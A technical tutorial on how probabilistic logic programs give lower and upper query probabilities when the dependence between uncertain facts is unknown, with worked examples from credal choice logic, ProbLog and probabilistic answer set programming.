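# Lower and upper query probabilities in probabilistic logic programs, and when to abstain

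## Logic programs with probabilities, and what marginal probabilities leave open

A logic program is a list of facts and if-then rules from which a computer works out further facts. Prolog is the best-known language for writing such programs. Programmers use them, for example, to trace connections in biological networks or to search other software for faults. A probabilistic logic program also includes uncertain facts, each labeled with the probability that it is true, and the user asks how probable some conclusion is.

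Most systems answer a query with a single probability. To compute it, they usually assume that the uncertain facts are independent, meaning that whether one fact is true doesn't change the probability of another. Without that assumption, the program fixes only marginal probabilities, which are the probabilities of each fact taken alone. Many joint distributions have the same marginals, and the query's probability can differ between them. Its smallest and largest possible values are called its lower and upper probability. If these are close together, the independence assumption hardly affects the answer, but if they are far apart, the answer depends largely on that assumption and it may be wiser to abstain.

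### Facts, rules and negation

The following program is the core of the running example in *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (De Raedt and Kimmig, 2013), a survey of the field.

```
0.1 :: burglary.
0.2 :: earthquake.
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
```

The first two lines are uncertain facts with their probabilities. The other two are rules, in which `:-` means "if". The part to the left of this sign is the head of the rule, and the part to the right is the body. A body may contain several conditions separated by commas, all of which must hold. Two rules with the same head work as an "or", so either a burglary or an earthquake sets off the alarm. A query is a statement the user wants to know the truth of, such as `alarm`, or several statements joined by "and". Rules may also contain variables, which start with a capital letter. For example, `calls(X) :- alarm, hears_alarm(X)`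 stands for a separate rule for each person X. Grounding the program means replacing the variables with names in every possible way.

Rules can also use negation. If we add a fifth line, `quiet :- not alarm`, the house is quiet whenever there is no way to derive `alarm` from the program. Logic programmers call this negation as failure, and it means they don't have to list everything that is false.

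Negation can leave a program without a definite meaning. Poole (1997), in *The Independent Choice Logic for modelling multiple agents under uncertainty*, gives two examples. The rules "a if not b" and "b if not a" support two sets of conclusions, one with a true and one with b true, while the single rule "a if not a" supports none. Such a set is called a stable model, and a statement is true in it exactly when it is a fact or the head of a rule whose body is true. Poole avoids both cases by admitting only acyclic programs, which always have exactly one stable model. A program is acyclic if its statements can be numbered so that the head of every grounded rule has a higher number than anything in its body. In the alarm program, the two facts can be numbered 1, `alarm` 2 and `quiet` 3.

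Riguzzi, in *Extended Semantics and Inference for the Independent Choice Logic*, points out that this condition rules out the textbook program for finding paths in a network, because grounding that program produces a rule with `path(a,a)` in both head and body. Riguzzi also defines a looser condition that allows many such programs, but the strict one is enough for the examples that follow.

### Possible worlds and their probabilities

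Once we know whether there is a burglary and whether there is an earthquake, the rules determine everything else. These two uncertain facts therefore give four possible worlds, each consisting of a choice of whether each fact is true and everything that follows from that choice. Sato's *A Statistical Learning Method for Logic Programs with Distribution Semantics* (1995) introduced the distribution semantics, which is based on this idea. A probability distribution over the facts determines the probability of each world, and the probability of a query is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true.

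If the facts are independent, the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities that each fact takes the truth value it has in that world. Burglary without earthquake has probability .1 × .8 = .08, earthquake without burglary .9 × .2 = .18, and both together .1 × .2 = .02. The alarm sounds in these three worlds, so it sounds with probability .28 and stays silent with probability .72. The full program adds that Mary hears the alarm with probability .7 and John with probability .4, and that whoever hears it calls. Mary calls in six of the resulting sixteen worlds, and De Raedt and Kimmig add up the probabilities of these six to get .196.

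ProbLog, a widely used language built on the same semantics, has an equivalent reading. For De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen, in *ProbLog* (2007), the probability of a query is the chance that it succeeds in a program sampled at random, each uncertain clause being in or out independently of the rest. In symbols, if p_i is the probability of fact i,

P(world) = ∏ p_i (over facts that are true) × ∏ (1 − p_i) (over facts that are false)

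P(query) = Σ P(world) (over worlds where the query is true)

The sum has to run over worlds, because summing over proofs of the query can count the same world twice. Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues (2010) show this in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog*, with a network of six uncertain links and therefore 64 worlds. The query is whether a path leads from c to d. A direct link exists with probability .9. A detour through e needs two links, with probabilities .8 and .5, so it exists with probability .4. Adding .9 and .4 gives 1.3, which is more than 1. The correct sum counts the detour only in worlds where the direct link is missing, which gives .9 + .4 × .1 = .94.

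Many uncertain things have more than two outcomes. A ball drawn from an urn may be red, green or blue, but only one of these. An alternative is a set of facts of which exactly one is true, and each member is an atomic choice. A yes-or-no fact is then an alternative with two members. A theory in Poole's independent choice logic consists of an acyclic program, a set of alternatives, and a probability for each atomic choice, adding up to 1 within each alternative. No atomic choice may belong to two alternatives or appear as the head of a rule. These restrictions guarantee that every combination of one member from each alternative yields a world.

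Poole, in *The Independent Choice Logic and Beyond* (2008), works through an example that is deliberately meaningless but has every ingredient. One alternative has members c1, c2 and c3, with probabilities .5, .3 and .2. The other has b1 and b2, with .9 and .1. The rules are:

```
f :- c1, b1.        f :- c3, b2.
d :- c1.            d :- not c2, b1.
e :- f.             e :- not d.
```

In the world that selects c2 and b1, no rule for f or d applies, so e is true by the last rule. The probability of this world is .3 × .9 = .27. Of the six worlds, e is true in four, with probabilities .45, .27, .03 and .02, so the probability of e is .77.

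### Where independence comes in

Sato's construction starts from any joint distribution over the facts, so the facts need not be independent. In Sato's small example, two dependent facts have marginal probabilities .4 and .5 and are both true with probability .1, where independence would make it .2. One conclusion of the program holds whenever at least one of the facts does, and its probability is .8 instead of the .7 it would be under independence.

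The languages built on top introduced the restriction to independent facts. *The Magic of Logical Inference in Probabilistic Programming* (Gutmann, Thon and colleagues, 2011) explains that these languages share their foundations and differ in how they define the distribution over the facts. ProbLog uses yes-or-no facts, and independent choice logic uses choices among several outcomes. Both assume that the facts or choices are independent. This is practical because a joint distribution over twenty yes-or-no facts takes more than a million numbers to write down, while the marginals take twenty. Under independence, those twenty determine the whole joint distribution. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) still describes the assumption as typical of probabilistic logic languages.

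### Two urns

How much hangs on the assumption is easiest to see in an example that Antonucci and Facchini (2018), in *A Credal Extension of Independent Choice Logic*, use to motivate their work. Someone draws one ball from each of two urns. In the first urn the proportions are .60 red, .30 green and .10 blue. In the second they are .20 red, .35 green and .45 blue. As a program this is two alternatives and no rules. The query is "the first ball is not green and the second is not red". (Antonucci and Facchini word it as "first not red, second not green", which does not match their own figures and would give .26 under independence and the interval [.05, .40] from the marginals.)

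If the draws are independent, the query has probability .70 × .80 = .56. In a second procedure, the first ball comes from the first urn as before, but the second must have a different colour, and a fair coin picks between the two colours still permitted. The second ball is then red with probability (.30 + .10) / 2 = .20, since the coin can pick red only after a green or blue first ball. The same calculation gives .35 for green and .45 for blue. The marginals are therefore unchanged, and separate tallies for the two balls could not distinguish the procedures. But the query now has probability .65. It always holds after a red first ball, which contributes .60, and it holds after a blue one if the coin picks green, which contributes .05.

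Other procedures give even lower and even higher answers. The table compares the two described so far with two extreme ones, all four of which have the same marginals.

| First, second ball | Query true? | Independent | Coin | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, red | no | .120 | 0 | .20 | 0 |
| red, green | yes | .210 | .30 | .05 | .25 |
| red, blue | yes | .270 | .30 | .35 | .35 |
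| green, red | no | .060 | .15 | 0 | .20 |
| green, green | no | .105 | 0 | .30 | .10 |
| green, blue | no | .135 | .15 | 0 | 0 |
| blue, red | no | .020 | .05 | 0 | 0 |
| blue, green | yes | .035 | .05 | 0 | 0 |
| blue, blue | yes | .045 | 0 | .10 | .10 |
| **Query** | | **.56** | **.65** | **.50** | **.70** |

No procedure can go beyond .50 or .70, and a count shows why. Imagine 100 pairs of draws that match the marginals exactly. In 70 of them the first ball is not green, and in 80 the second is not red. That leaves only 20 pairs in which the second ball is red. Even if all 20 are among the 70, the other 50 of the 70 have a second ball that is not red, so the two events coincide at least 50 times. They cannot coincide more than 70 times, because the first event happens only 70 times. For any two events with probabilities a and b the same reasoning gives

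max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b).

Unlike an "and", an "or" becomes less probable as its events overlap more, if their marginal probabilities stay fixed. In the alarm program, the alarm has probability .20 if every burglary happens during an earthquake, .28 if the two are independent, and .30 if they never coincide. For Poole's six-world example, the range is .70 to .90, and independence gives .77.

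### Known and unknown dependence

Languages with independent alternatives can express dependence. The coin procedure, for example, is easy to write in independent choice logic. One alternative holds the colours of the first ball, a second holds heads and tails, and rules such as `second(green) :- first(red), heads` determine the colour of the second ball. The colours of the two balls are then dependent even though the alternatives are independent. Poole shows that any Bayesian network, that is, any model built from the probabilities of each variable given the variables it directly depends on, translates into independent alternatives plus rules.

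But the translation needs those conditional probabilities, which someone with only the two sets of proportions does not have. Whatever rules that person writes, the program will still denote one joint distribution out of many that fit the proportions equally well. Antonucci and Facchini likewise say that ordinary programs can handle a dependence the modeller can specify, but that complete ignorance of the dependence requires a different semantics.

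Their remedy is to use a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. Here it contains every joint distribution compatible with what the program states. All four columns in the table belong to the credal set of the two urns. So does any mixture of them, since mixing distributions that share the same marginals preserves those marginals. Mixtures of the last two columns produce every answer from .50 to .70. The lower probability of a query Q is the minimum of P(Q) over the credal set, and the upper probability is the maximum. For a small program, both can be found by linear programming, the standard method for optimising a sum under linear constraints. Credal choice logic, the language that Antonucci and Facchini build on this idea, also lets a programmer leave some dependences unspecified while declaring others absent.

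The credal set attaches no weights to its members, so the interval [.50, .70] gives no reason to treat .60 as more likely than .50 or .70. The lower probability that the query is false is 1 − .70 = .30, and the upper probability is 1 − .50 = .50.

When a program specifies only marginals, the independence answer always lies in the interval, because the independent distribution belongs to the credal set. Further information can exclude that distribution, and the independence answer may then fall outside the interval. Wang and colleagues give a toy program for diagnosing heart disease in a patient with chest pain. An abnormal electrocardiogram has probability .03, and a high level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, has probability .02. Under independence, the probability of both is .0006, though the marginals alone allow anything up to .02. The program also specifies that 90% of patients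 with chest pain and high troponin have an abnormal electrocardiogram, which raises the probability of both to .018, thirty times the independence figure. For heart disease itself, Wang and colleagues report .07% under independence against a true range of 1.5% to 2.1%. They note that the numbers are invented and have no medical standing, but the example shows how far off the product rule can be for rare facts that tend to occur together.

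### A wide interval and an even chance

A query probability of .5 may be fixed by the marginal probabilities or may depend on assuming independence. Suppose a program contains one fact, "the coin lands heads", with probability .5. The marginal fixes the probability of heads, so the lower and upper probabilities are both .5. Now suppose a program has two switches, each on with probability .5, and the query is whether exactly one is on. If the switches are independent, the probability is again .5. But if they always move together it is 0, and if each is on exactly when the other is off it is 1. The marginals alone therefore allow any probability in the interval [0, 1].

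A system that reports only the answer under independence gives .5 for both queries. For the coin, this is a known chance, so a bet at even odds is fair, but for the switches it comes entirely from the assumption that they are independent. Records of how often both switches are on together would narrow their interval, possibly to a point far from .5, whereas the coin has no joint behaviour to record. Both intervals treat each marginal probability of .5 as exact, so if the program's probabilities come from a small sample, the width of the interval does not reflect that uncertainty.

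## Writing a program whose choices may depend on each other

In the two-urn example, someone who knew only the marginals could assume nothing about how the balls depended on each other. Most larger programs mix known and unknown dependence. An engineer may be sure that a machine's power supply is independent of the operator's shift, yet have no idea whether two of its sensors tend to fail together. Credal choice logic, the language of Antonucci and Facchini, handles such cases by sorting a program's alternatives into groups, allowing any dependence within a group and none between groups.

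### The parts of a program

Antonucci and Facchini's running example concerns Andrea, who lives in Milan. On a working day it rains with probability .1, she has her car with probability .5, and she works late with probability .2. She visits her parents if it rains or if she has the car. If she neither visits them nor works late, she meets her friends. Suppose we don't know how rain and the car go together, but we are confident that late work is unrelated to both. The program then looks like this:

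```
choice space 1:   { r: .1,  nr: .9 }    { c: .5,  nc: .5 }
choice space 2:   { w: .2,  nw: .8 }

p :- r.
p :- c.
h :- not p, nw.
```

The letters `r`, `c` and `w` stand for rain, car and working late, and `nr`, `nc` and `nw` for their opposites. Andrea visits her parents if `p` is true and meets her friends if `h` is true.

The acyclic rules and the marginal probabilities work as in Poole's independent choice logic, but the grouping is new. The first two lines form a family of choice spaces, each of which is a set of alternatives.

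As before, an atomic choice may not be the head of a rule, so `c :- r` is illegal. Alternatives in the same choice space may now share atoms, but those in different choice spaces still may not, because a shared atom would make the spaces dependent. Antonucci and Facchini need shared atoms for rankings, where "horse 2 finishes third" is both a possible place for horse 2 and a possible result for third place.

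If each alternative has its own choice space, the program is an ordinary independent choice logic program. If all alternatives share one choice space, the program specifies nothing about their joint distribution beyond the marginals.

### From choices to a set of distributions

A total choice selects exactly one atomic choice from each alternative. The selections must be coherent, meaning that an atom selected from one alternative must also be selected from any other alternative that contains it. Andrea's alternatives don't overlap, so she has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 total choices, each with its own possible world.

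The probabilities come from each choice space separately. For a given space, take every coherent selection from its alternatives and collect all the distributions over these selections that have the stated marginals. In Andrea's first choice space there are four selections, and a single unknown number t, the probability of rain and car together, determines them all:

P(r, c) = t
P(r, nc) = .1 − t
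P(nr, c) = .5 − t
P(nr, nc) = .4 + t

None of these can be negative, so t lies between 0 and .1. The possible distributions form a line segment from (0, .1, .5, .4) to (.1, 0, .4, .5). (Antonucci and Facchini print both end points with the last two numbers swapped, which would give the car a marginal of .4 or .6.) The second choice space has only one distribution, (.2, .8).

To get a distribution over worlds, pick one compatible distribution P_i from each choice space and multiply:

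P(world) = P_1(selection from space 1) × … × P_k(selection from space k)

The program's credal set contains every distribution that arises this way. Antonucci and Facchini call this set the strong extension of the marginals.

When every alternative has its own choice space, the formula reduces to the product of the marginals of the selected atoms. Antonucci and Facchini's equation 2, which covers this case, mistakenly also multiplies by 1 − μ(a) for every atom a that the total choice did not select, where μ(a) is the marginal of a. Such factors are correct in ProbLog, where a program lists only the fact and has no separate atom for its being false. But here "not `r`" and "`nr`" are the same event, so the printed formula counts each choice twice. It gives .1296 instead of .36 for the world in which Andrea meets her friends, and the probabilities of the eight worlds add up to only .2788. The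 numbers in their examples come from the correct product.

The word "strong" comes from research on credal networks, which are Bayesian networks with sets of probabilities in place of single ones. Da Rocha, Cozman and de Campos (2012), in *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities*, call two variables strongly independent if they are independent in every extreme point of their joint credal set. An extreme point is a distribution that is not a mixture of others in the set, like either end of the segment above. The definition covers only extreme points because mixing can destroy independence. Suppose there are two pairs of switches, each pair has its own choice space, and each switch is on with probability .5. In one product distribution, the two switches in each pair always match. In another, they never match. If a coin toss decides between these distributions, you can tell from the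 first pair whether the second matches, so the pairs have become dependent.

A set of products may therefore not be convex, meaning that it may lack some mixtures of its members. As da Rocha and colleagues point out, this doesn't affect the bounds, because the probability of a query under a mixture is an average of its probabilities under the distributions being mixed. But it contradicts Antonucci and Facchini's proposition that the strong extension is the largest closed convex set of distributions that agree with the marginals. The proposition is correct for programs with one choice space. With two or more, the strong extension may not be convex, and it usually leaves out many distributions that have the right marginals.

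### Three answers for Andrea

Andrea meets her friends in only one of the eight worlds, the one with no rain, no car and no late work. If all three alternatives are independent, its probability is .9 × .5 × .8 = .36.

Now suppose that all three are in one choice space. Out of 100 working days, 10 are rainy, Andrea has the car on 50, and she works late on 20. Any one of these keeps her from her friends. If no two of them ever fall on the same day, they take up 80 days, the most they can, and leave 20 free. If rain and late work occur only on days when she has the car, 50 days are free, which is the most possible because the car alone takes up the other 50. The interval is therefore [.20, .50].

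The program above leaves only the dependence between rain and the car unspecified. The probability of neither is .4 + t, which lies between .4 and .5. Late work is independent of both, so we multiply by .8 to get the interval [.32, .40].

The table shows distributions that produce all these values.

| Rain | Car | Late | All independent | All open: lowest | All open: highest | Rain and car open: lowest | Rain and car open: highest |
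|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | .01 | 0 | .10 | 0 | .02 |
| yes | yes | no | .04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .08 |
| yes | no | yes | .01 | 0 | 0 | .02 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | .04 | .10 | 0 | .08 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | .09 | 0 | .10 | .10 | .08 |
| no | yes | no | .36 | .50 | .30 | .40 | .32 |
| no | no | yes | .09 | .20 | 0 | .08 | .10 |
| **no** | **no** | **no** | **.36** | **.20** | **.50** | **.32** | **.40** |

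All five columns have the same marginals. But in the column with the lowest value, .20, Andrea never works late on a day when she has the car, whereas under independence she would both have the car and work late on 10% of days. That distribution is therefore not in the strong extension of the program with two choice spaces.

### Which independences to declare

Three alternatives can be grouped in five ways, and each grouping gives its own interval for `h`.

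| Grouping | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| all three independent | .36 | 0 |
| rain and late work open, car independent | [.35, .40] | .05 |
| rain and car open, late work independent | [.32, .40] | .08 |
| car and late work open, rain independent | [.27, .45] | .18 |
| all three open | [.20, .50] | .30 |

Learning whether the car is independent of the rest is most useful for this query, since that alone cuts the width from .30 to .05. Learning the same about rain cuts it only to .18.

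Declaring a false independence can produce an interval that excludes the right answer, whereas leaving out a true one only makes the interval wider than necessary. For example, Andrea may take the car on days when she expects to stay late, because the trains run less often in the evening. If she works late only on those days, and it also rains only on those days, she meets her friends with probability .50, but the program with late work in its own choice space allows at most .40. An alternative should therefore get its own choice space only if there is some reason to believe in the independence, such as a separate physical mechanism, a random draw, or records of how the facts occur together, and not just because it makes computation easier.

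Putting a fact in a separate choice space also assumes more than independence between pairs of facts. Suppose Andrea knows from her records that late work is independent of rain and of the car. Late work could still depend on the combination of the two. Take the query "she works late exactly when rain and car agree", where they agree if both are true or both are false. The probability that they agree is .4 + 2t, which is between .4 and .6. If late work is independent of the pair, this probability is the same on late days as on other days, and the query has the interval [.44, .56]. If late work is independent only of each fact separately, the probability can be .6 on late days and .4 on other days, or the reverse, and the interval widens to [.40, .60].

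A modeller who knows exactly how the choices depend on each other can express this with rules. Antonucci and Facchini mention the case where Andrea takes the car with probability .95 if it rains and .45 if it doesn't. The marginal is still .1 × .95 + .9 × .45 = .50. To encode this dependence, we replace the alternative for the car with one for rainy days and one for dry days, and add a rule for each. The answer is then .9 × .55 × .8 = .396, close to the top of [.32, .40]. Partial knowledge is harder to express. If we know only that rain doesn't make her less likely to take the car, then t is at least .05 and the interval shrinks to [.36, .40], but we can't express this with any grouping into choice spaces.

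Declaring some independences implies others, which can be used to check the program. Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *On the Independencies Hidden in the Structure of a Probabilistic Logic Program*, wrote a program that finds conditional independences from the clauses alone, whatever their probabilities. It uses d-separation, a test for independence based on the graph of a Bayesian network. By the same reasoning, if late work has its own choice space in Andrea's program, it must be independent of her visits to her parents, which depend only on rain and the car. If her diary shows fewer visits on late days, late work belongs in the same choice space as rain and the car. The check has to use all days, because visits and late work are dependent among the days when she didn't meet her friends, even if the program is right. On such a day, she must have visited her parents if she didn't work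 late.

### What research on neural networks adds

In neurosymbolic systems that combine neural networks with logic programs, a network takes an image and assigns a probability to each symbol, such as "the red light is on", and a logic program derives an answer from the symbols. The network is usually trained only on whether the final answer was right, not on which symbols were. Most of these systems treat the symbols as independent given the image, and researchers have been arguing about this assumption since 2024.

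van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, showed what this rules out. Their example is a traffic light whose red and green lights are never on together. Under independence, a network satisfies this constraint with probability 1 − P(red) × P(green), which reaches 1 only if one of the two probabilities is 0. Training on the constraint therefore pushes the network to be certain that one particular light is off, without any evidence. It cannot represent the belief that exactly one light is on and that either is equally likely. The credal set for two marginals of .5 does contain this distribution.

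Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blamed the training instead, which had included no examples that violate the constraint. They used handwritten digits as lights, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and added examples with both lights on. Their independent networks then learned to recognise all four configurations. A network with one joint distribution over the four did worse, because it put all three permitted configurations into the same output. Faronius and Dos Martires also argued that independent choices can express any distribution if the program has suitable rules, much as the coin procedure did for the urns.

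The main point of the reply, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), is that the traffic light is an easy case, since an example with both lights on shows what a 1 looks like. In a harder test, the network was shown two digits, each 0 or 1, and was told only whether they differed. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gives the right answer. All 20 independent networks solved the task, but 11 of them had swapped the digits, with high confidence. When the digits differ, the training data support (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally, so a well-calibrated network would give each a probability of .5. Independence makes this impossible, because marginals of .5 would put .25 on each of the four combinations. The two switches in the earlier example are in the same position. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*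 (2025), an introduction to such shortcuts, uses the same digits to motivate methods without the independence assumption.

In the same experiments, however, replacing the independent network with one that had a joint distribution only reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy on the digits from 55 percentage points to 45. The gap fell to 7 points only when training also rewarded the joint network for spreading its probability evenly over all combinations consistent with the answer.

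The benefit also depends on the task. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), the network fills in the symbols gradually, taking earlier ones into account, so it can represent dependence. When adding four-digit numbers, whose digits are unrelated, it was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 92.6% for a competitor that assumes independence. On a task designed to permit wrong readings of the digits, it read 62% of them correctly in unfamiliar combinations, while the networks that assume independence read 39% correctly.

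*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) examines a different shortcut, treating the constraints rather than the symbols as independent. This did little harm in learning to read Sudoku boards but a lot in arithmetic, because neighbouring columns of a sum must agree on the carried digit, and treating them as independent lets them disagree. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, call independence "a modelling choice, not a general requirement" of the field.

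These systems use training data to search for one better joint distribution. Someone with only marginals has no such data, so choosing a different joint distribution would replace one guess with another. But the traffic light and carried-digit examples suggest a rule for grouping alternatives: two facts belong in the same choice space if a known constraint links them.

### Marginals estimated from data

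The intervals so far leave out sampling error in the marginals. Suppose Andrea's marginals come from 100 days, with 10 days of rain, 50 with the car and 20 of late work. The standard error of a frequency p from n observations is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives .03, .05 and .04. Two standard errors either way give rough 95% intervals of [.04, .16] for rain, [.40, .60] for the car and [.12, .28] for late work.

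A higher value for any of the three makes Andrea less likely to meet her friends, so the upper ends of these intervals give the lower probability of `h`, and the lower ends give the upper probability. The table shows the results, along with those for the same frequencies over 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

| Grouping | Exact marginals | 10,000 days | 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three independent | .36 | [.35, .37] | [.24, .51] |
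| rain and car open | [.32, .40] | [.30, .41] | [.17, .53] |
| all three open | [.20, .50] | [.18, .51] | [0, .60] |

If we assume independence and estimate the marginals from 100 days of data, sampling error makes the query probability almost as uncertain as if we knew the marginals exactly but knew nothing about the dependence. More data reduces the sampling error but not the uncertainty from unknown dependence.

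If all three records cover the same 100 days and their dates can be matched, it is better to count the days without rain, car or late work. If there are 36 such days, the rough 95% interval is [.26, .46], with no assumption about dependence. Open choice spaces are for records that can't be matched, for instance because they come from different sources or because someone kept only the totals.

Credal choice logic as published takes a single probability for each atomic choice. In their experiments, Antonucci and Facchini smooth the frequencies, replacing k out of n with (k + 1)/(n + 2) for a yes-or-no fact. This prevents a probability of 0 for something that hasn't happened yet, but the program still uses the result as an exact probability. Allowing intervals takes a small change to the definition, requiring each distribution to keep an atom's probability between two limits instead of matching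 a single value. Da Rocha and colleagues work with networks in which each variable has its own credal set, and they build the strong extension from these sets in the same way. They also note that replacing a credal set with separate intervals for each outcome always gives an outer bound. For example, if we know that an urn holds as many green balls as blue ones, separate intervals for the two colours lose that information.

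Interval marginals have limits too. The probability that three 95% intervals are all correct may be as low as 85%, so the resulting bounds are no longer certain to contain the answer. Rainy days tend to come in runs, so 100 consecutive days provide less information than the 100 independent days the formula is meant for. And if the rain figure covers the whole year while the others cover only winter, widening the intervals to account for sample size doesn't correct the mismatch.

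### Programs that no distribution fits

A program can follow all the rules of credal choice logic and still have an empty credal set. Suppose a rota for three night guards requires exactly one of Ann and Bob to be on duty, exactly one of Bob and Carl, and exactly one of Ann and Carl, and each guard works half of the nights. With one atom per guard, this gives a single choice space with the alternatives {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Every atom has a marginal of .5, so the probabilities in each alternative add up to 1.

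But no night can satisfy this rota. If Ann is on duty, Bob and Carl must both be off, which leaves nobody on duty from the second pair. If Ann is off, Bob and Carl must both be on, which is one too many. The program therefore has no coherent total choice, possible world or distribution, so its queries have no lower or upper probability.

Antonucci and Facchini state that the credal set is never empty. This is true if no two alternatives share an atom, because the independent distribution then always belongs to the set. It can be false when alternatives overlap, as when there are three atoms and each pair of them forms an alternative. Physicists know this pattern from quantum measurements, and *A Combinatorial Approach to Nonlocality and Contextuality* (2012) calls it the triangle scenario. Giving each atom probability 1/2 is the only way to make all three pairs add up to 1, so checking these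 sums does not reveal the problem.

Even when a program has a possible world, there may be no distribution that fits its probabilities. Adding a fourth guard, Dora, to each of the three alternatives gives {a, b, d}, {b, c, d} and {a, c, d}. The only possible world is now the one in which Dora works alone, so she must be on duty with probability 1. If the program gives her .2 and each of the others .4, every alternative still adds up to 1, but no distribution has these marginals. Checking whether any distribution fits a program is a probabilistic satisfiability problem, and programs with overlapping alternatives need this check before anyone computes bounds.

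## Other ways a logic program can stand for a set of distributions

In credal choice logic, the rules and marginal probabilities are exact, so intervals have width only because the dependence between alternatives is unknown. Other languages allow for uncertainty about what follows from the facts, how probable the facts are, or which outcome a piece of evidence supports. They also return a lower and an upper probability, but these numbers mean something different in each language, so it helps to identify what is unknown before choosing one.

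### Rules that leave the conclusion open

In answer set programming, a program may have several stable models, which programmers in this field call answer sets. Azzolini, Mazzotta and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, use this running example:

```
0.2::a.
0.3::b.
q :- a.
q ; nq :- b.
```

The semicolon means "or". For instance, `a` might be a signal failure, which always delays a certain train, and `b` might be snow, which sometimes does. If it snows, the train is late (`q`) or on time (`nq`), and the last rule doesn't settle which. An answer set contains only what the rules require, so if a signal failure has already made the train late, the last rule adds nothing.

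| True facts | Probability | Answer sets | Where `q` is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | .56 | { } | nowhere |
| b | .24 | {b, q} and {b, nq} | in one of the two |
| a | .14 | {a, q} | everywhere |
| a, b | .06 | {a, b, q} | everywhere |

The facts are independent, as in ProbLog, so each world has an exact probability. The lower probability of `q` is the total probability of the worlds where `q` is in every answer set, .14 + .06 = .20. The upper probability also includes the worlds where `q` is in some but not all answer sets, which brings it to .44.

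Cozman and Mauá (2017), in *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs*, call this the credal semantics and trace it to work Lukasiewicz published in 2005. The credal set contains every distribution that divides each world's probability among that world's answer sets, in any proportion. If γ is the share of snow-only days on which the train is late, then P(q) = .20 + .24γ, where γ can be anything from 0 to 1.

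Negation can have the same effect as a semicolon. In an example from Cozman and Mauá, a person sleeps if they are not working and don't have insomnia, and works if they are not sleeping. Insomnia has probability .3. If the person has insomnia, they work. Otherwise the program has two answer sets, one with sleep and one with work. The interval is therefore [0, .7] for sleep and [.3, 1] for work.

Several answer sets don't always produce a wide interval. *Specifying Credal Sets With Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (Mauá and Cozman, 2023) encodes the Monty Hall problem, in which a prize is placed at random behind one of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, the host opens another door without the prize, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. If the prize is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others, which gives two answer sets. Switching loses in both, so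 the probability of winning by switching is exactly 2/3 however the host chooses between those doors.

Another of their programs shows that a wide interval expresses ignorance only if the open rule stands for something unknown, and not for a decision that someone is about to make. The program generates a random network of four nodes, and an open rule gives each node one of three colours. The colouring succeeds if no two linked nodes have the same colour, and the interval for success is [.021, .998]. The lower end is the probability that the network has no links, since only then does every colouring succeed. The upper end is the probability that at least one colouring succeeds. If a computer is going to search for a successful colouring, it will find one whenever one exists, so the probability of success is .998.

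### Open rules and open dependence together

Now suppose we also don't know how signal failures and snow go together. Let s be the probability of snow without a signal failure. Under independence, s is .8 × .3 = .24. If signals fail only when it snows, s falls to .30 − .20 = .10, and if the two never coincide, it rises to .30. This gives

P(q) = .20 + γs, with 0 ≤ γ ≤ 1 and .10 ≤ s ≤ .30.

The unknown γ comes from the rule and the unknown s from the joint distribution of the facts.

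| Snow without a signal failure | Failures only in snow (s = .10) | Independent (s = .24) | Never together (s = .30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| never delays the train (γ = 0) | .20 | .20 | .20 |
| delays it half the time (γ = .5) | .25 | .32 | .35 |
| always delays it (γ = 1) | .30 | .44 | .50 |

If both the dependence and γ are left open, the interval is [.20, .50]. The credal semantics covers only the middle column, [.20, .44], so it misses the right answer if failures and snow tend not to occur together and snow nearly always causes delays. Within each row, only the dependence varies, and the interval's width is 0 if γ = 0 and .20 if γ = 1. Knowing how often snow delays the train would narrow the interval to a width of .20 or less, while knowing that snow and failures are independent would only narrow it to .24.

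The same method works for any program that leaves open both the choice among a world's answer sets and the dependence between its facts. The query's lower probability is the lower probability of the set of worlds where the query is in every answer set, and its upper probability is the upper probability of the set where it is in at least one. Both are computed without assuming a particular dependence between the facts.

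### Worlds without answer sets

A rule with an empty head forbids a combination. For example, adding `:- a, b` to the program forbids signal failures and snow from occurring together. The world with both, which has probability .06, now has no answer set. If we add up the remaining worlds as before, `q` gets a lower probability of .14 and its negation gets an upper probability of .80. These should add up to 1, but they add up to .94 because the world with no answer set is left out. The credal semantics is therefore undefined for a program with such a world.

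The independence assumption is the cause here. Independent facts with probabilities .2 and .3 must both hold 6% of the time, which the new rule forbids. If we don't assume independence, the rule implies only that s = .30, and the interval is [.20, .50]. P-log, another probabilistic language, keeps independence and rescales the probabilities of the remaining worlds to sum to 1. But here that would change the stated probabilities, lowering `a` from .20 to about .15 and `b` from .30 to about .26.

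Sometimes the rules are contradictory, like "a if not a". In Cozman and Mauá's example, a village barber shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves, and the barber is a villager with probability .5. Under the well-founded semantics, an alternative that always gives a single distribution, "the barber shaves himself" is false or "undefined", each with probability .5.

Cozman and Mauá object that nobody knows what to do with a probability of "undefined". The well-founded semantics also cannot reason by cases. Given the rules `x if not y`, `y if not x`, `p if x` and `p if y`, it leaves `p` undefined, even though `p` is true in both answer sets. As a compromise, the *dPASP* system (Geh, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2023) can restrict undefined values to worlds without an answer set.

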